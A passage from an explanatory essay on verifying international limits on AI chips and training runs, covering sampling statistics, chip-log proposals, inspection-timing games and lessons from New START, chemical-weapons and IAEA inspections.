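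$$p = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{qN}{S}\right)^n$$

With $q = 0.5$, the number of checks in Fist and Grunewald's case rises from 229 to 459. Halving $q$ roughly doubles the number of checks needed, as long as violations are rare.

More checks help only if the inspectors' mistakes are random. A tired inspector who misreads half the labels will eventually catch a false one. But if a holder can make a substitute chip pass the test every time, $q$ is zero, and the inspectors need a different test because repeating the same one will never expose the chip. Fist and Grunewald propose giving each office a camera to look for tampering and a plug-in scanner to read the chip's identifier. A dead chip with a false label might get past the camera but not the scanner.

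Nuclear inspectors also combine quick and careful tests, because a cheat can choose how much to take from each item. Even a crude instrument will detect an emptied item, but a cheat who removes only a little from each has to tamper with many more of them. In the manual's uranium plant, suppose the quick test detects a loss only if it exceeds a fifth of the item's contents. A cheat who stays below that limit has to tamper with at least 375 items instead of 75, so inspectors can catch him by precisely measuring only 96 items, alongside the quick test of 470.

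A chip is either present or missing, but its holder can use it for forbidden work part of the time, such as a fifth. An inspector who only checks that the chip is present will not detect this.

### Several chips from the same server

The basic formula requires independent draws, but the missing chips don't have to be scattered. If inspectors draw 229 serial numbers from the whole registry, their chance of picking a missing chip is the same whether the 10,000 missing chips came from one warehouse or a thousand.

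The problem arises when inspectors save effort by checking chips that sit together. H100s usually come eight to a server, so an inspector who has opened a server for one chip may as well read all eight numbers. Suppose smugglers always take whole servers. If one of the eight chips is there, the other seven are there too, and reading their numbers adds nothing. Inspectors who check 232 chips in 29 servers have in effect made 29 draws, and their detection probability is

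$$1 - 0.99^{29} \approx 25\%$$

instead of 90 per cent. If the smugglers had instead taken one chip from each of 10,000 servers, the same 29 servers would give about 91 per cent, because 8 per cent of all servers would have a gap.

Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. Statisticians describe them with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of chips checked at each stop and $\rho$ measures how far the condition of one chip predicts that of its neighbours, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If inspectors check 100 chips in each building and $\rho$ is only 0.1, the 100 chips are worth about nine independent draws. Inspectors therefore gain more from visiting another building than from reading more serial numbers in the one they are in.

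Mailing chips to an office avoids much of the problem, because collecting one chip from each of 229 sites needn't cost much more than collecting 229 from one site. Clustering also helps inspectors once they find a gap, since the neighbouring chips are the obvious place to look for more gaps.

### Sampling the chips' logs

Counting chips can't reveal a forbidden training run if no chips are missing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to check use and possession in the same visit. (Chinchilla is a large language model from 2022.) In his design, chips would keep traces of their work, and inspectors would read the traces on a random sample.

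Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called its weights. A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so each chip in a training cluster holds a slice of the weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware would pause its work, copy the slice to storage, and record a short digital fingerprint that only this slice could have produced. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each copy. The operator would also have to keep a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. For each fingerprint inspectors found, the operator would have to show which run had produced it, and the inspectors would re-run short stretches of that training on a computer that both sides trusted.

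Shavit doesn't rely on chips to report their logs remotely, because an owner with unlimited physical access can eventually defeat a chip's security. Most ways of doing so leave damage, however. An inspector would therefore confirm the serial number, read the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

$$s \geq \frac{T_m}{T} \cdot \frac{\ln(1 - p)}{\ln(1 - qN/C)}$$

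This is the formula for imperfect inspections, with $C$ as the number of chips the holder has. Each chip can perform $a$ FLOP a day, so a forbidden run of $H$ FLOP that lasts $T$ days needs at least $N = H/(aT)$ chips. The firmware makes $f$ copies a day on average, so the probability that a chip used in the run holds at least one copy after a monitoring period of $T_m$ days is $q = 1 - e^{-fT_m}$. With one copy every ten days and a 30-day period, $q$ is 95 per cent. The formula includes the factor $T_m/T$ because inspectors get several chances to catch a run that lasts several periods.

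The firm with 1,000 H100s would need about 965 of them to complete a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in 30 days at 40 per cent of peak speed. A randomly chosen chip would therefore have about a 92 per cent chance of holding a trace of the run, whereas finding the sale of 50 chips took 45 checks. A large training run is easier to catch by sampling than the sale of a few chips, because it leaves traces on so many chips.

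Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run within 30 days, for runs of various sizes. He cautiously assumed that the chips are H100s running at full speed. Real chips run slower, so a cheat would need more of them.

| Training run to be caught | Checks a year, 100,000 chips | Checks a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP (GPT-3, 2020) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
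| $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP (PaLM, 2022) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| $9.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP (projection) | 771 | 77,200 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP (projection) | 60 | 6,020 |

The last column matters because several firms, or a government that controls them, could pool a few chips from each firm for one run. To catch such a run, inspectors would have to treat all the world's chips as if they belonged to one holder. For a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit calculates that catching a run of about $10^{25}$ FLOP would take roughly 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. His hypothetical stock is equal to 30 million H100s, not far above the 22 million implied for the end of 2025.

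A stricter limit requires many more inspectors. With 22 million H100-equivalents in the world and the limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, Shavit's equation gives about 1.7 million checks a year, or 1,700 inspectors. Those checks would reliably catch only runs of at least twice the limit. A copy made before the run passed $10^{24}$ FLOP doesn't prove a violation, because the operator might have stopped the run at that point. To catch runs just over the limit, inspectors would have to set $H$ at half the limit and do twice as many checks.

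A cheat might try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit finds that this lowers the detection probability by less than 5 per cent, even if the run takes 100 times as long, because inspectors have more rounds in which to find the chips. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either. The total chip-time and the expected number of copies stay the same, but the copies are spread over more chips.

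### Whether the logs could work

The sampling arithmetic is the most reliable part of Shavit's proposal. He presents the design as a set of open technical problems, and the hardest is telling a true transcript from a forged one. Earlier researchers had proposed tests for whether someone really trained a model, and others then found ways to fool those tests. Shavit's problem looks even harder, because a cheater knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. If inspectors accept a forged transcript, $q$ is zero for that run, however many chips they sample.

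Firms also use these chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no simple way for the firmware to recognise which jobs are AI training. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from logging. Inspectors could then vouch only for the chips that the operator had let them monitor.

Later assessments are cautiously favourable. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists activity logs, chip identifiers and records of large training runs as things inspectors could examine in a data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of logging weights on individual chips as slightly below medium and estimates that it would take one to five years. It rates the transcript test as medium, with an estimate of one to three years. These ratings are expert judgements about what engineers could build, not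 evidence that either method would withstand a government trying to cheat. The same paper suggests trying the logging on existing chips, although it would be more useful on chips with strong security.

### Chips that are not on the list

All these results assume that the missing or misused chips are on the list from which inspectors draw their sample. The 76 checks would expose the loss of 3 per cent of the world's computing capacity only if all 660,000 H100-equivalents had been registered before smugglers took them. If only a tenth had been registered, about 0.3 per cent of the listed chips would be missing, and inspectors would need about 770 checks. If none had been registered, inspectors could check every entry in the registry without finding a chip missing.

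Shavit's design has the same weakness. Governments would monitor the factories and follow each chip to its final owner to prevent secret stockpiles. But manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features the design requires, and governments may be unable to find some of them. Somebody could train a forbidden model on 1,000 unregistered H100s, and inspectors would never check those chips because they draw serial numbers from the registry.

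## Fixed dates, random dates and the inspection game

Inspectors also have to decide when to visit. The firm with 1,000 H100s needs about 29 days for a forbidden training run. If inspectors visit on the first day of every quarter, the firm can start on 2 January, finish by the end of the month and serve customers for the next two months. Unless the chips store a record of past use, the inspectors will find nothing wrong on 1 April, even if they check all 1,000.

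### How quickly inspectors must come

Let $t$ be the time from the first forbidden act until the violator has what he wants, and let $d$ be the interval between visits. Detection is timely if inspectors find the violation before $t$ has passed. With fixed dates, they can be sure of arriving in time only if $d$ is no longer than $t$. In the example, they would have to come every 29 days, or about 13 times a year.

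The IAEA applies the same reasoning to nuclear material. It calls the time needed to turn a material into bomb components the conversion time, and allows one to three months for the plutonium in spent fuel. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, gives 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and about a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency uses these times to set a timeliness detection goal for each category of material, which it then uses to decide how often to inspect. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* points out that conversion time leaves out moving the material and assembling the device, so a real violator would need somewhat longer.

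Few agencies can make all the visits this rule requires. According to Roberts, the IAEA rarely met its timeliness goals. Between 1987 and 2010, the amount of nuclear material under its safeguards grew about fivefold, while the number of days its inspectors worked stayed roughly the same.

A regulator with too few inspectors can at least stop keeping to a timetable. Suppose it picks dates at random, so that a visit is equally likely on any day, with one every $d$ days on average. The chance that at least one visit falls within the violation is then

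$$1 - e^{-t/d}$$

If inspectors visit at random, once every 90 days on average, they have about a 28 per cent chance of arriving during the 29-day training run, compared with zero when the visits fell on fixed quarterly dates.

Random dates can delay the discovery of a lasting violation, though. If a firm sells 50 chips for good, they will be missing at every later visit, so fixed quarterly visits give inspectors a chance to discover the gap within 90 days. With random dates, there is a 37 per cent chance of no visit within 90 days and a 14 per cent chance of none within 180. Fixed dates are therefore better against violations that last longer than the interval between visits, while random dates are better against shorter ones. A regulator worried about both can fix the dates of some visits and choose the rest at random. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside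 reviews of AI developers, lists unannounced random spot checks among its options, but notes that periodic reviews are easier to plan and let evaluators compare a developer's performance over time.

### What people do with a timetable

There is good evidence that people learn inspectors' habits. In a field experiment on fish vendors, *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) varied how often inspectors checked for illegal sales of hake and how predictable their visits were. Hiding the fish was about 3.5 times as common where visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other combination. Frequent visits on a regular schedule gave vendors the best chance to learn the schedule. Some vendors also evaded the rules by freezing their fish. In markets with predictable visits, freezing rose from 7.2 per cent in the first half of the month to 10 per cent in the second.

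Facilities can still time their compliance around unannounced inspections if the dates are easy to guess. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) studied American nursing homes, where inspections are typically unannounced but often follow a predictable rhythm. The homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached, and patients' survival followed the same pattern. The researchers estimate that unpredictable dates could increase effort as much as 12 per cent more inspections would.

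This is a modest gain, and nursing homes that let standards slip are not much like a state planning a secret programme. A determined violator should benefit more from a known date, because he can fit the whole violation between inspections.

In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle model a manager who inspects a worker. They find that predictable inspections are best when the worker's effort mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones when it mainly prevents breakdowns. A limit on weapons or chips is closer to the second case, since the regulator wants to prevent violations.

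### Dresher's game

An inspector who uses random dates still has to choose the odds. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the American research organisation RAND, Dresher (1962) treated this choice as a game against an opponent who thinks ahead. His examples were items from an assembly line under a limit on military production, and seismic events under a nuclear test ban.

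The game has $n$ periods, and the inspector has $m < n$ inspections. The violator may break the rule in at most one period and can count the inspections so far. In each period, both sides decide simultaneously. The inspector scores +1 for an inspection in the same period as the violation, −1 if the violation falls in a period without an inspection, and 0 if there is no violation. The game is zero-sum, so the violator loses whatever the inspector wins.

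With two periods and one inspection, the inspector's scores are:

| | Violator acts in period 1 | Violator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in period 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Inspector waits | −1 | 0 |

If the inspector uses the only visit in period 1 and the violator waits, the violator can cheat in period 2 without being caught, and the inspector scores −1. If both wait in period 1, the inspector is certain to visit in period 2, so the violator does nothing and the inspector scores 0.

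The inspector can't commit to either row, because a violator who expected it would choose the column that costs the inspector a point. Suppose instead that the inspector visits in period 1 with probability $p$. The expected scores are

$$\text{violator acts in period 1: } p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

$$\text{violator waits: } -p$$

The violator will act in whichever period gives the inspector the lower expected score, so the inspector does best by making the two scores equal. Setting $2p - 1 = -p$ gives $p = 1/3$ and an expected score of −1/3, which game theorists call the value of the game. The same calculation for the violator shows that it should act in period 1 with probability 1/3.

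The inspector therefore holds the visit back two times out of three, because the visit deters violations only until it is used. If both sides play this way, then on average, out of every nine games, the inspector catches a violation in one and misses a violation in four, and no violation occurs in the other four.

Dresher found the value for any number of periods and inspections, and von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, supplied the inspector's odds:

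$$p = \frac{s(n-1,\,m-1)}{s(n,m)}, \qquad \text{value} = -\frac{\binom{n-1}{m}}{s(n,m)}, \qquad s(n,m) = \sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{n}{i}$$

Here $\binom{n}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ periods out of $n$, and $p$ is the probability of a visit in the first period. After each period, the inspector puts the remaining numbers of periods and visits into the same formula.

For a training run that takes about a month, a year has 12 periods:

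| Visits in the year | Chance of a visit in the first month | Value to the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | −0.85 |
| 2 | 15% | −0.70 |
| 4 | 29% | −0.42 |
| 6 | 41% | −0.18 |
| 8 | 48% | −0.04 |
| 12 | 100% | 0 |

An inspector who spread four visits evenly would have a 33 per cent chance of visiting in the first month. The best probability is 29 per cent, because the inspector benefits from keeping visits in reserve. An inspector with a single visit should choose each of the first 11 months with a probability of 1/13, and the last month with a probability of 2/13.

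In Dresher's model, eight visits are worth almost as much to the inspector as twelve. A violator who waits will probably find that the inspector has enough visits left to cover every remaining month, and one who acts at once runs a 48 per cent risk of being caught. That risk cancels nearly all of his expected gain, but only because Dresher set the loss from a failed violation equal to the gain from a successful one.

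### Penalties and published odds

In Dresher's game, the inspector's best result is catching a violation, but most regulators would rather have no violation. Later models therefore drop the zero-sum assumption. The inspector scores zero if the other side complies and loses something even if it catches a violation, because the inspections have failed to deter it. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, explain that the best plan in a zero-sum game depends only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities, whereas a model of deterrence also needs political ones, such as how much a government wants the weapon and how much it fears discovery.

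A simple case shows how the penalty matters. Suppose a successful violation is worth 1 to the violator, a failed one costs him $b$, and the inspector visits with probability $p$ every month without ever running out of visits. The violator expects to gain $(1 - p) - pb$, and has no reason to cheat if

$$p \geq \frac{1}{1 + b}$$

If the penalty equals the gain, the inspector has to visit in half of all months. If the penalty is nine times the gain, visiting in one month out of ten is enough, or about 1.2 visits a year.

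The inspector also gains by announcing the odds of an inspection, though not the dates. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) call this leadership in their survey *Inspection Games*. Without this commitment, an inspector who was sure that a firm would comply would save the visit, and the firm, knowing this, would cheat. An inspector bound by a public random draw can't hold back the visit in this way. In von Stengel's version, the inspector keeps the same odds as before, but the firm now complies for as long as any inspections remain. If there are two periods and one visit, and a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as a missed one, the announcement cuts the inspector's expected loss from 2/3 to 1/3.

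The violator still acts once the visits run out, which is a weakness of any fixed annual number. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead set an overall frequency and use a public random device to choose the dates.

Inspectors can also accuse the innocent. A regulator that makes 2,000 visits a year to honest holders and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of them has 20 firms to clear. Avenhaus and Krieger include such errors in many of their models because a false alarm often harms both sides. A stricter test catches more violators but produces more false alarms, and if regulators punish the innocent, firms have less reason to comply because compliance no longer guarantees that they avoid punishment.

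### One team and several suspects

An inspectorate usually watches several parties at once. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyses how to divide a limited effort between two of them. The best division depends on whether each extra hour of inspection adds more or less to the detection probability than the hour before.

Random checks of serial numbers are the first kind. Suppose two firms may each have sold 50 of their 1,000 chips, and inspectors have time for 90 checks. If they make 45 checks at each firm, they have a 90 per cent chance of catching a firm that sold chips. If they make all 90 at one firm chosen at random, they have a 99 per cent chance of catching that firm but no chance of catching the other, so each firm's risk of being caught is only about 50 per cent.

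The opposite holds if a half-finished inspection is nearly worthless. Suppose that reconciling a data centre's complete work records takes ten days and always exposes a forbidden run, but that five days' work exposes it only a quarter of the time. If inspectors have ten days available for two firms, they should toss a coin and spend the whole period at one of them. Each firm then faces a 50 per cent risk of exposure, instead of the 25 per cent it would face if the time were split equally. According to the analysis, rules that fix the division in advance can also waste a good deal of effort, so a treaty that gives every party the same quota may do so.

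*Short Notice Random Inspections* describes how, with no real growth in the IAEA's budget, researchers considered having nuclear inspectors randomly choose the dates of their visits and even which plants to visit, as well as which items to check.

### How real regimes differ from the model

To use the deterrence formula, a regulator needs to know what a violation is worth to the violator. It can estimate this from market prices for a chip reseller, but can hardly do so for a government. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization*, Ward and Schneider (2016) worked out how to divide a limited inspection budget, using a simulated uranium enrichment plant. They had to repeat the calculation for violators with different aims, because the best plan depended on how much the violator valued the quantity and quality of the material. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence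 "essentially non-quantifiable".

Von Stengel drops Dresher's limit of one violation and allows many, with different rewards, as when a thief takes nuclear material in several steps and the last theft completes a bomb. The inspector's best odds of visiting on each date stay the same, and the inspector doesn't need to know whether an earlier violation succeeded. This holds only if the penalty at each step is proportional to what that step would have gained, which no ordinary schedule of fines achieves. But the expected damage with 12 months and four visits rises from 0.42 to almost exactly 1 if the violator tries as often as he can.

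The assumption of a certain penalty is the least realistic. In 2012 Roberts saw no consensus on what to do about states that may have broken their nuclear commitments. Suppose that authorities punish only a fraction $c$ of the violations they discover, and that the violator otherwise keeps his gain. The condition for deterrence becomes

$$p \geq \frac{1}{c\,(1 + b)}$$

If the penalty is nine times the gain from cheating, the inspector must visit in one month out of ten to deter it when every detected violation is punished, and in one month out of five when half are. If fewer than a tenth are punished, even monthly visits won't deter cheating, so more inspectors can't make up for governments that refuse to act on what they find.

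Meeting a timeliness goal also doesn't show that inspectors would have detected a violation. Roberts examined the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity and found that the IAEA appeared to meet its goals formally in all four, but it detected the violation only in North Korea.

Surprise is also hard to achieve. Inspectors sometimes have to negotiate their arrival and travel with the host state, and the IAEA considers whether a state's conditions allow effective short-notice random inspections. Even a day's warning could be too much for chips, because an operator can quickly switch them to permitted work.

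### What a constantly updated registry adds

A registry that holders update every day shortens the interval between checks from 90 days to one only if the entries are true. A firm could lend 200 chips to a forbidden project for a month and still report all of them present in each of its 30 daily updates. If the chips are back before the next visit, inspectors will find nothing to contradict those reports.

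Daily entries become much more useful when inspectors test some of them without warning. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, propose this for uranium enrichment plants. Each day the operator reports the state of the plant to a secure electronic "mailbox", as operators of some fuel plants already did. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes the essential condition, which is that the operator must declare the contents of each item before knowing whether an inspection will follow. The declared items must also stay available for an agreed time. Inspectors can then draw conclusions about the items they didn't check, because the operator couldn't make honest entries only on inspection days.

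In the case of the borrowed chips, inspectors making 12 random visits a year would have about a 63 per cent chance of arriving during the month of false entries. The chance would be the same if the firm reported only every 90 days, but the firm could then tell inspectors that the 200 chips had left the day before and that their departure would appear in the next report.

The waiting period helps inspectors check chips that leave permanently. If a firm must keep chips for a week after declaring them scrapped or sold, inspectors can test a week's departures on each visit instead of a day's. Twelve visits, at least a week apart, would cover about 23 per cent of the year's declared departures, compared with 3 per cent if the chips could leave the same day.

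A regulator could also choose where to inspect next based on changes in the registry, such as a large transfer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests event-based reviews of this kind between scheduled ones, but predicts disagreement over which events warrant one. Such reviews also depend on the developer to report the event. A violator who writes his own entries will avoid any that would trigger an inspection, so some visits have to remain random unless the information comes from another source, such as automatic location reports from the chips.

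## Treaties that combined declarations with inspections

Operators using the secure mailbox had to declare what they held before they knew whether anyone would check. The United States and Russia followed a similar rule for their long-range nuclear weapons under New START, a treaty in force from February 2011 to February 2026. From 2018, the treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and a total of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

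### One New START inspection

Suppose that American inspectors visited a Russian missile base in 2019. The two countries already shared a database of the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of the weapons covered by the treaty, which the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) describes as extensive. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier, equivalent to a chip's serial number. Twice a year, each side updated its figures, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Say that this base had 30 missiles and 120 warheads.

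Between updates, each side had to notify the other when a missile moved or changed status. If the other side moved a missile from its silo into storage, the United States could infer that the missile's warheads were no longer deployed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation expected the United States to learn the deployment and maintenance routine of each missile and bomber over time.

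The Americans then decided to use one of that year's inspections. Russia got at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but learned which base it would visit only after the team had landed. The base then had to restrict the movement of missiles and launchers so that nobody could remove incriminating items before the inspectors arrived.

Before the inspectors chose one missile to check, the Russians had to state how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried. The inspectors then counted the warheads on the missile they had chosen. The Russians could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors could still count the shapes underneath. The inspectors could also read the missile's identifier and compare it with the database.

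Suppose that five of the 30 missiles secretly carried six warheads instead of four. If the base commander told the truth, he would report 130 warheads, and his government might have to explain why it was over the limit. If he reported four on every missile, the inspectors would have a one in six chance of choosing one of the five and exposing the lie. A difference between their count and the last update could be innocent, because the update might be almost six months old, but a difference from what the commander had said that morning would be much harder to explain.

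The chance of catching a small violation across the whole country was lower. Inspectors could count the warheads on only ten missiles a year. If Russia had 500 deployed missiles and had put extra warheads on 25 of them, ten random checks would find at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

With extra warheads on only five missiles, the figure falls to about 10 per cent. These are lower limits if intelligence helped the Americans to choose the base. A government also had more to lose from exposure than a chip reseller does, so even a modest risk might have deterred it. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations, made this argument to the Senate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. He testified that each side would know the other had a good chance of discovering differences between reports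 and reality.

### Eighteen visits a year

Each country could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed weapons, like the one above, and eight were "Type Two" visits to places with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage sites. The previous treaty, START I, had allowed 28 inspections. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that each Type One visit combined two kinds of START I inspection, one to check the data and one to count warheads, so the 18 visits were equivalent to 28 under START I. There were also fewer sites to inspect. Russia had 35 open to inspection, compared with 70 in four former Soviet republics under START I.

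The two countries carried out 328 inspections between them before the pandemic halted visits in 2020. The full quota for nine years was 324, so both sides used nearly every visit they were allowed.

Despite the short notice, these visits were quota inspections of declared sites, not challenge inspections. The inspecting country didn't have to give grounds for suspicion, but it couldn't choose a building that wasn't in the database. START I had a separate category of "suspect-site inspections", which appears in the equipment list in the State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, but New START did not. If Russia had hidden a missile at an undeclared site, the Americans would have had to find it by other means, chiefly satellites.

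### Chemical plants and tanks

The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer to a possible chip regime because it covers thousands of plants, most of them privately owned. Each year, member states declare plants that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities and plants that make large amounts of many ordinary organic chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) chooses which plants to inspect. For the lower-risk groups, it selects plants at random, weighted by geography and what it knows about each plant, and gives five days' notice. Inspectors check that the plant's activities match the declaration and that it isn't making the most dangerous chemicals.

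For these lower-risk plants, the treaty also limits how many inspections a country must accept in a year. If it has declared $N$ of them, the maximum is

$$\min(3 + 0.05N,\ 20)$$

A country with 40 such plants can receive five inspections, or one for every eight plants, while a country with 1,000 can receive 20, or one for every 50. If ten of those 1,000 plants broke the rules, 20 random inspections would have only about an 18 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them. Under a chip treaty with a similar cap, inspections would be least thorough in the countries with the most hardware.

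Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year at some 5,000 declared plants, or roughly one for every 20 plants. It visited the plants with the most dangerous chemicals more often. Most of the problems inspectors found were errors in declarations, such as a plant that should not have been on the list. Exporters' and importers' figures for listed chemicals often disagree, as they do in the UN arms register. No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have exposed a weapons programme. That could mean the inspections deter cheating at declared plants, or that anyone making chemical weapons does it somewhere else.

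The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Its members exchanged lists every year showing which unit held what and where. Inspectors could visit a declared site at 36 hours' notice and the host could not refuse, though it could refuse a request to search an area outside the declared sites. Each state had to accept inspections equal to 20 per cent of its listed units and facilities in the first four months, to check the initial figures, and eventually 15 per cent a year. At the later rate, a listed unit could expect a visit about every seven years on average, whatever the size of its country's army.

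The first dispute under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe was about which weapons had to be declared. Before signing, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty didn't apply. It also transferred three army divisions to its coastal defence forces and claimed that their equipment no longer counted. Other members objected, and in 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to make equivalent reductions. Neither move required a false declaration, and more inspections of the declared sites would not have settled the dispute. Russia stopped taking part in the data exchanges and inspections in 2007 and left the treaty in 2023.

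### New START without inspections, then without data

Arms control treaties have combined data exchanges, notifications and inspections since the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. It is hard to tell how much each contributes while all three are working. Their separate contributions are easier to see in New START and the IAEA's work in Iran, where the three stopped at different times.

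| Period | Declarations | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| New START, 2011 to early 2020 | Complete | 18 a year by each side |
| New START, 2020 to February 2023 | Complete | None |
| New START, February 2023 to February 2026 | None from Russia | None |
| Iran, before February 2021 | Nuclear material, planned plants and related activities | Declared plants, centrifuge workshops and some other places |
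| Iran, February 2021 to June 2025 | Mainly existing plants and their material | Declared plants |
| Iran, since June 2025 | Almost none | Occasional, at undamaged plants |

The United States and Russia agreed to suspend inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* recounts. They kept exchanging data and notifications for almost three more years. American officials could still see how many warheads Russia declared at each base and track individual missiles into and out of storage, but they could no longer check whether a missile declared with four warheads carried four. Submitting a false figure also became less risky, because no inspectors would come to check it.

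In August 2022, Russia formally closed its sites to inspectors. According to TASS's *FACTBOX*, a summary by the Russian state news agency, the foreign ministry blamed Western sanctions, saying they had created problems with flights, visas and payments and made it impossible for Russian inspectors to work in the United States. Whatever the real motive, an inspection treaty evidently depends on travel arrangements that a political dispute can disrupt. Data exchanges don't require travel, and the one under this treaty continued for another six months.

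On 28 February 2023, Russia stopped sending data and notifications as well. The United States responded by withholding its own data starting in March and its notifications starting in June. The treaty's joint commission, where the two sides normally discussed discrepancies, did not meet.

The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024, gives the best account of the effect. The department still had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits. But it could not give Russia's total numbers of weapons, describe any reductions, or determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout the year. It thought Russia had probably been close to that limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times.

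In successive reports after the suspension, the State Department reached the same conclusion about large-scale activity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Satellites can observe silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The State Department similarly explains that the treaty's measures supplied information that national technical means (satellites and other remote intelligence) could not provide on their own.

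Without the twice-yearly figures, the Americans had no baseline for the total, and without notifications they couldn't easily follow changes as missiles went in and out of service. They also needed Type One inspections to get the warhead count for each missile at a base and to check one of those counts in person. The department admits that restoring all three would not have removed every uncertainty about the number of warheads.

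How much this mattered also depended on how close Russia was to the limit. In September 2022, it had declared 1,549 warheads, one below the maximum. Suppose American intelligence could estimate the total to within 50. If Russia's last figure had been 1,400, and nothing suggested a build-up, officials could probably have concluded that it was complying. They could not have concluded this when the last figure was 1,549. A chip limit would raise the same problem, because checking a holder near the limit requires much more precision than checking one far below it.

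Under New START, officials lost both inspections and data but could still rule out a large violation. The State Department did not judge that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security. The treaty never had a period with inspections but no data, so its history doesn't show how useful inspections would have been by themselves.

### After New START expired

In September 2025, Russia proposed that it and the United States keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty ended. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Moscow would continue to observe the limits if Washington did. According to the news article *State Department Official*, Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary for arms control, said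 that he knew of no informal agreement to keep observing them.

American officials can still estimate Russia's forces, but they can no longer find Russia in violation of New START because the treaty has expired. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* lists several reporting duties that ended with the treaty. The executive branch had to certify each year that American satellites and other means were good enough to monitor Russian compliance, and notify the Senate of any sign that Russia planned to break out of the limits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to fill these gaps through the annual defence bill.

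Six months after the expiry, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Washington has called for talks that include China. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Such a statement does not give either side new data or a right to inspect.

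### Iran after February 2021

Parts of Iran's inspection regime ended in a different order. In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and access to places beyond declared nuclear plants. It also stopped giving early notice of new plants, and inspectors lost access to the workshops where Iran made and assembled centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

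Inspectors continued to visit the declared plants. They were still making near-daily inspections in Iran before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA could therefore report in detail on the uranium at those plants. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's total enriched uranium on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kilograms. Of this, 440.9 kilograms were enriched up to 60 per cent, fairly close to the about 90 per cent used in weapons, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it.

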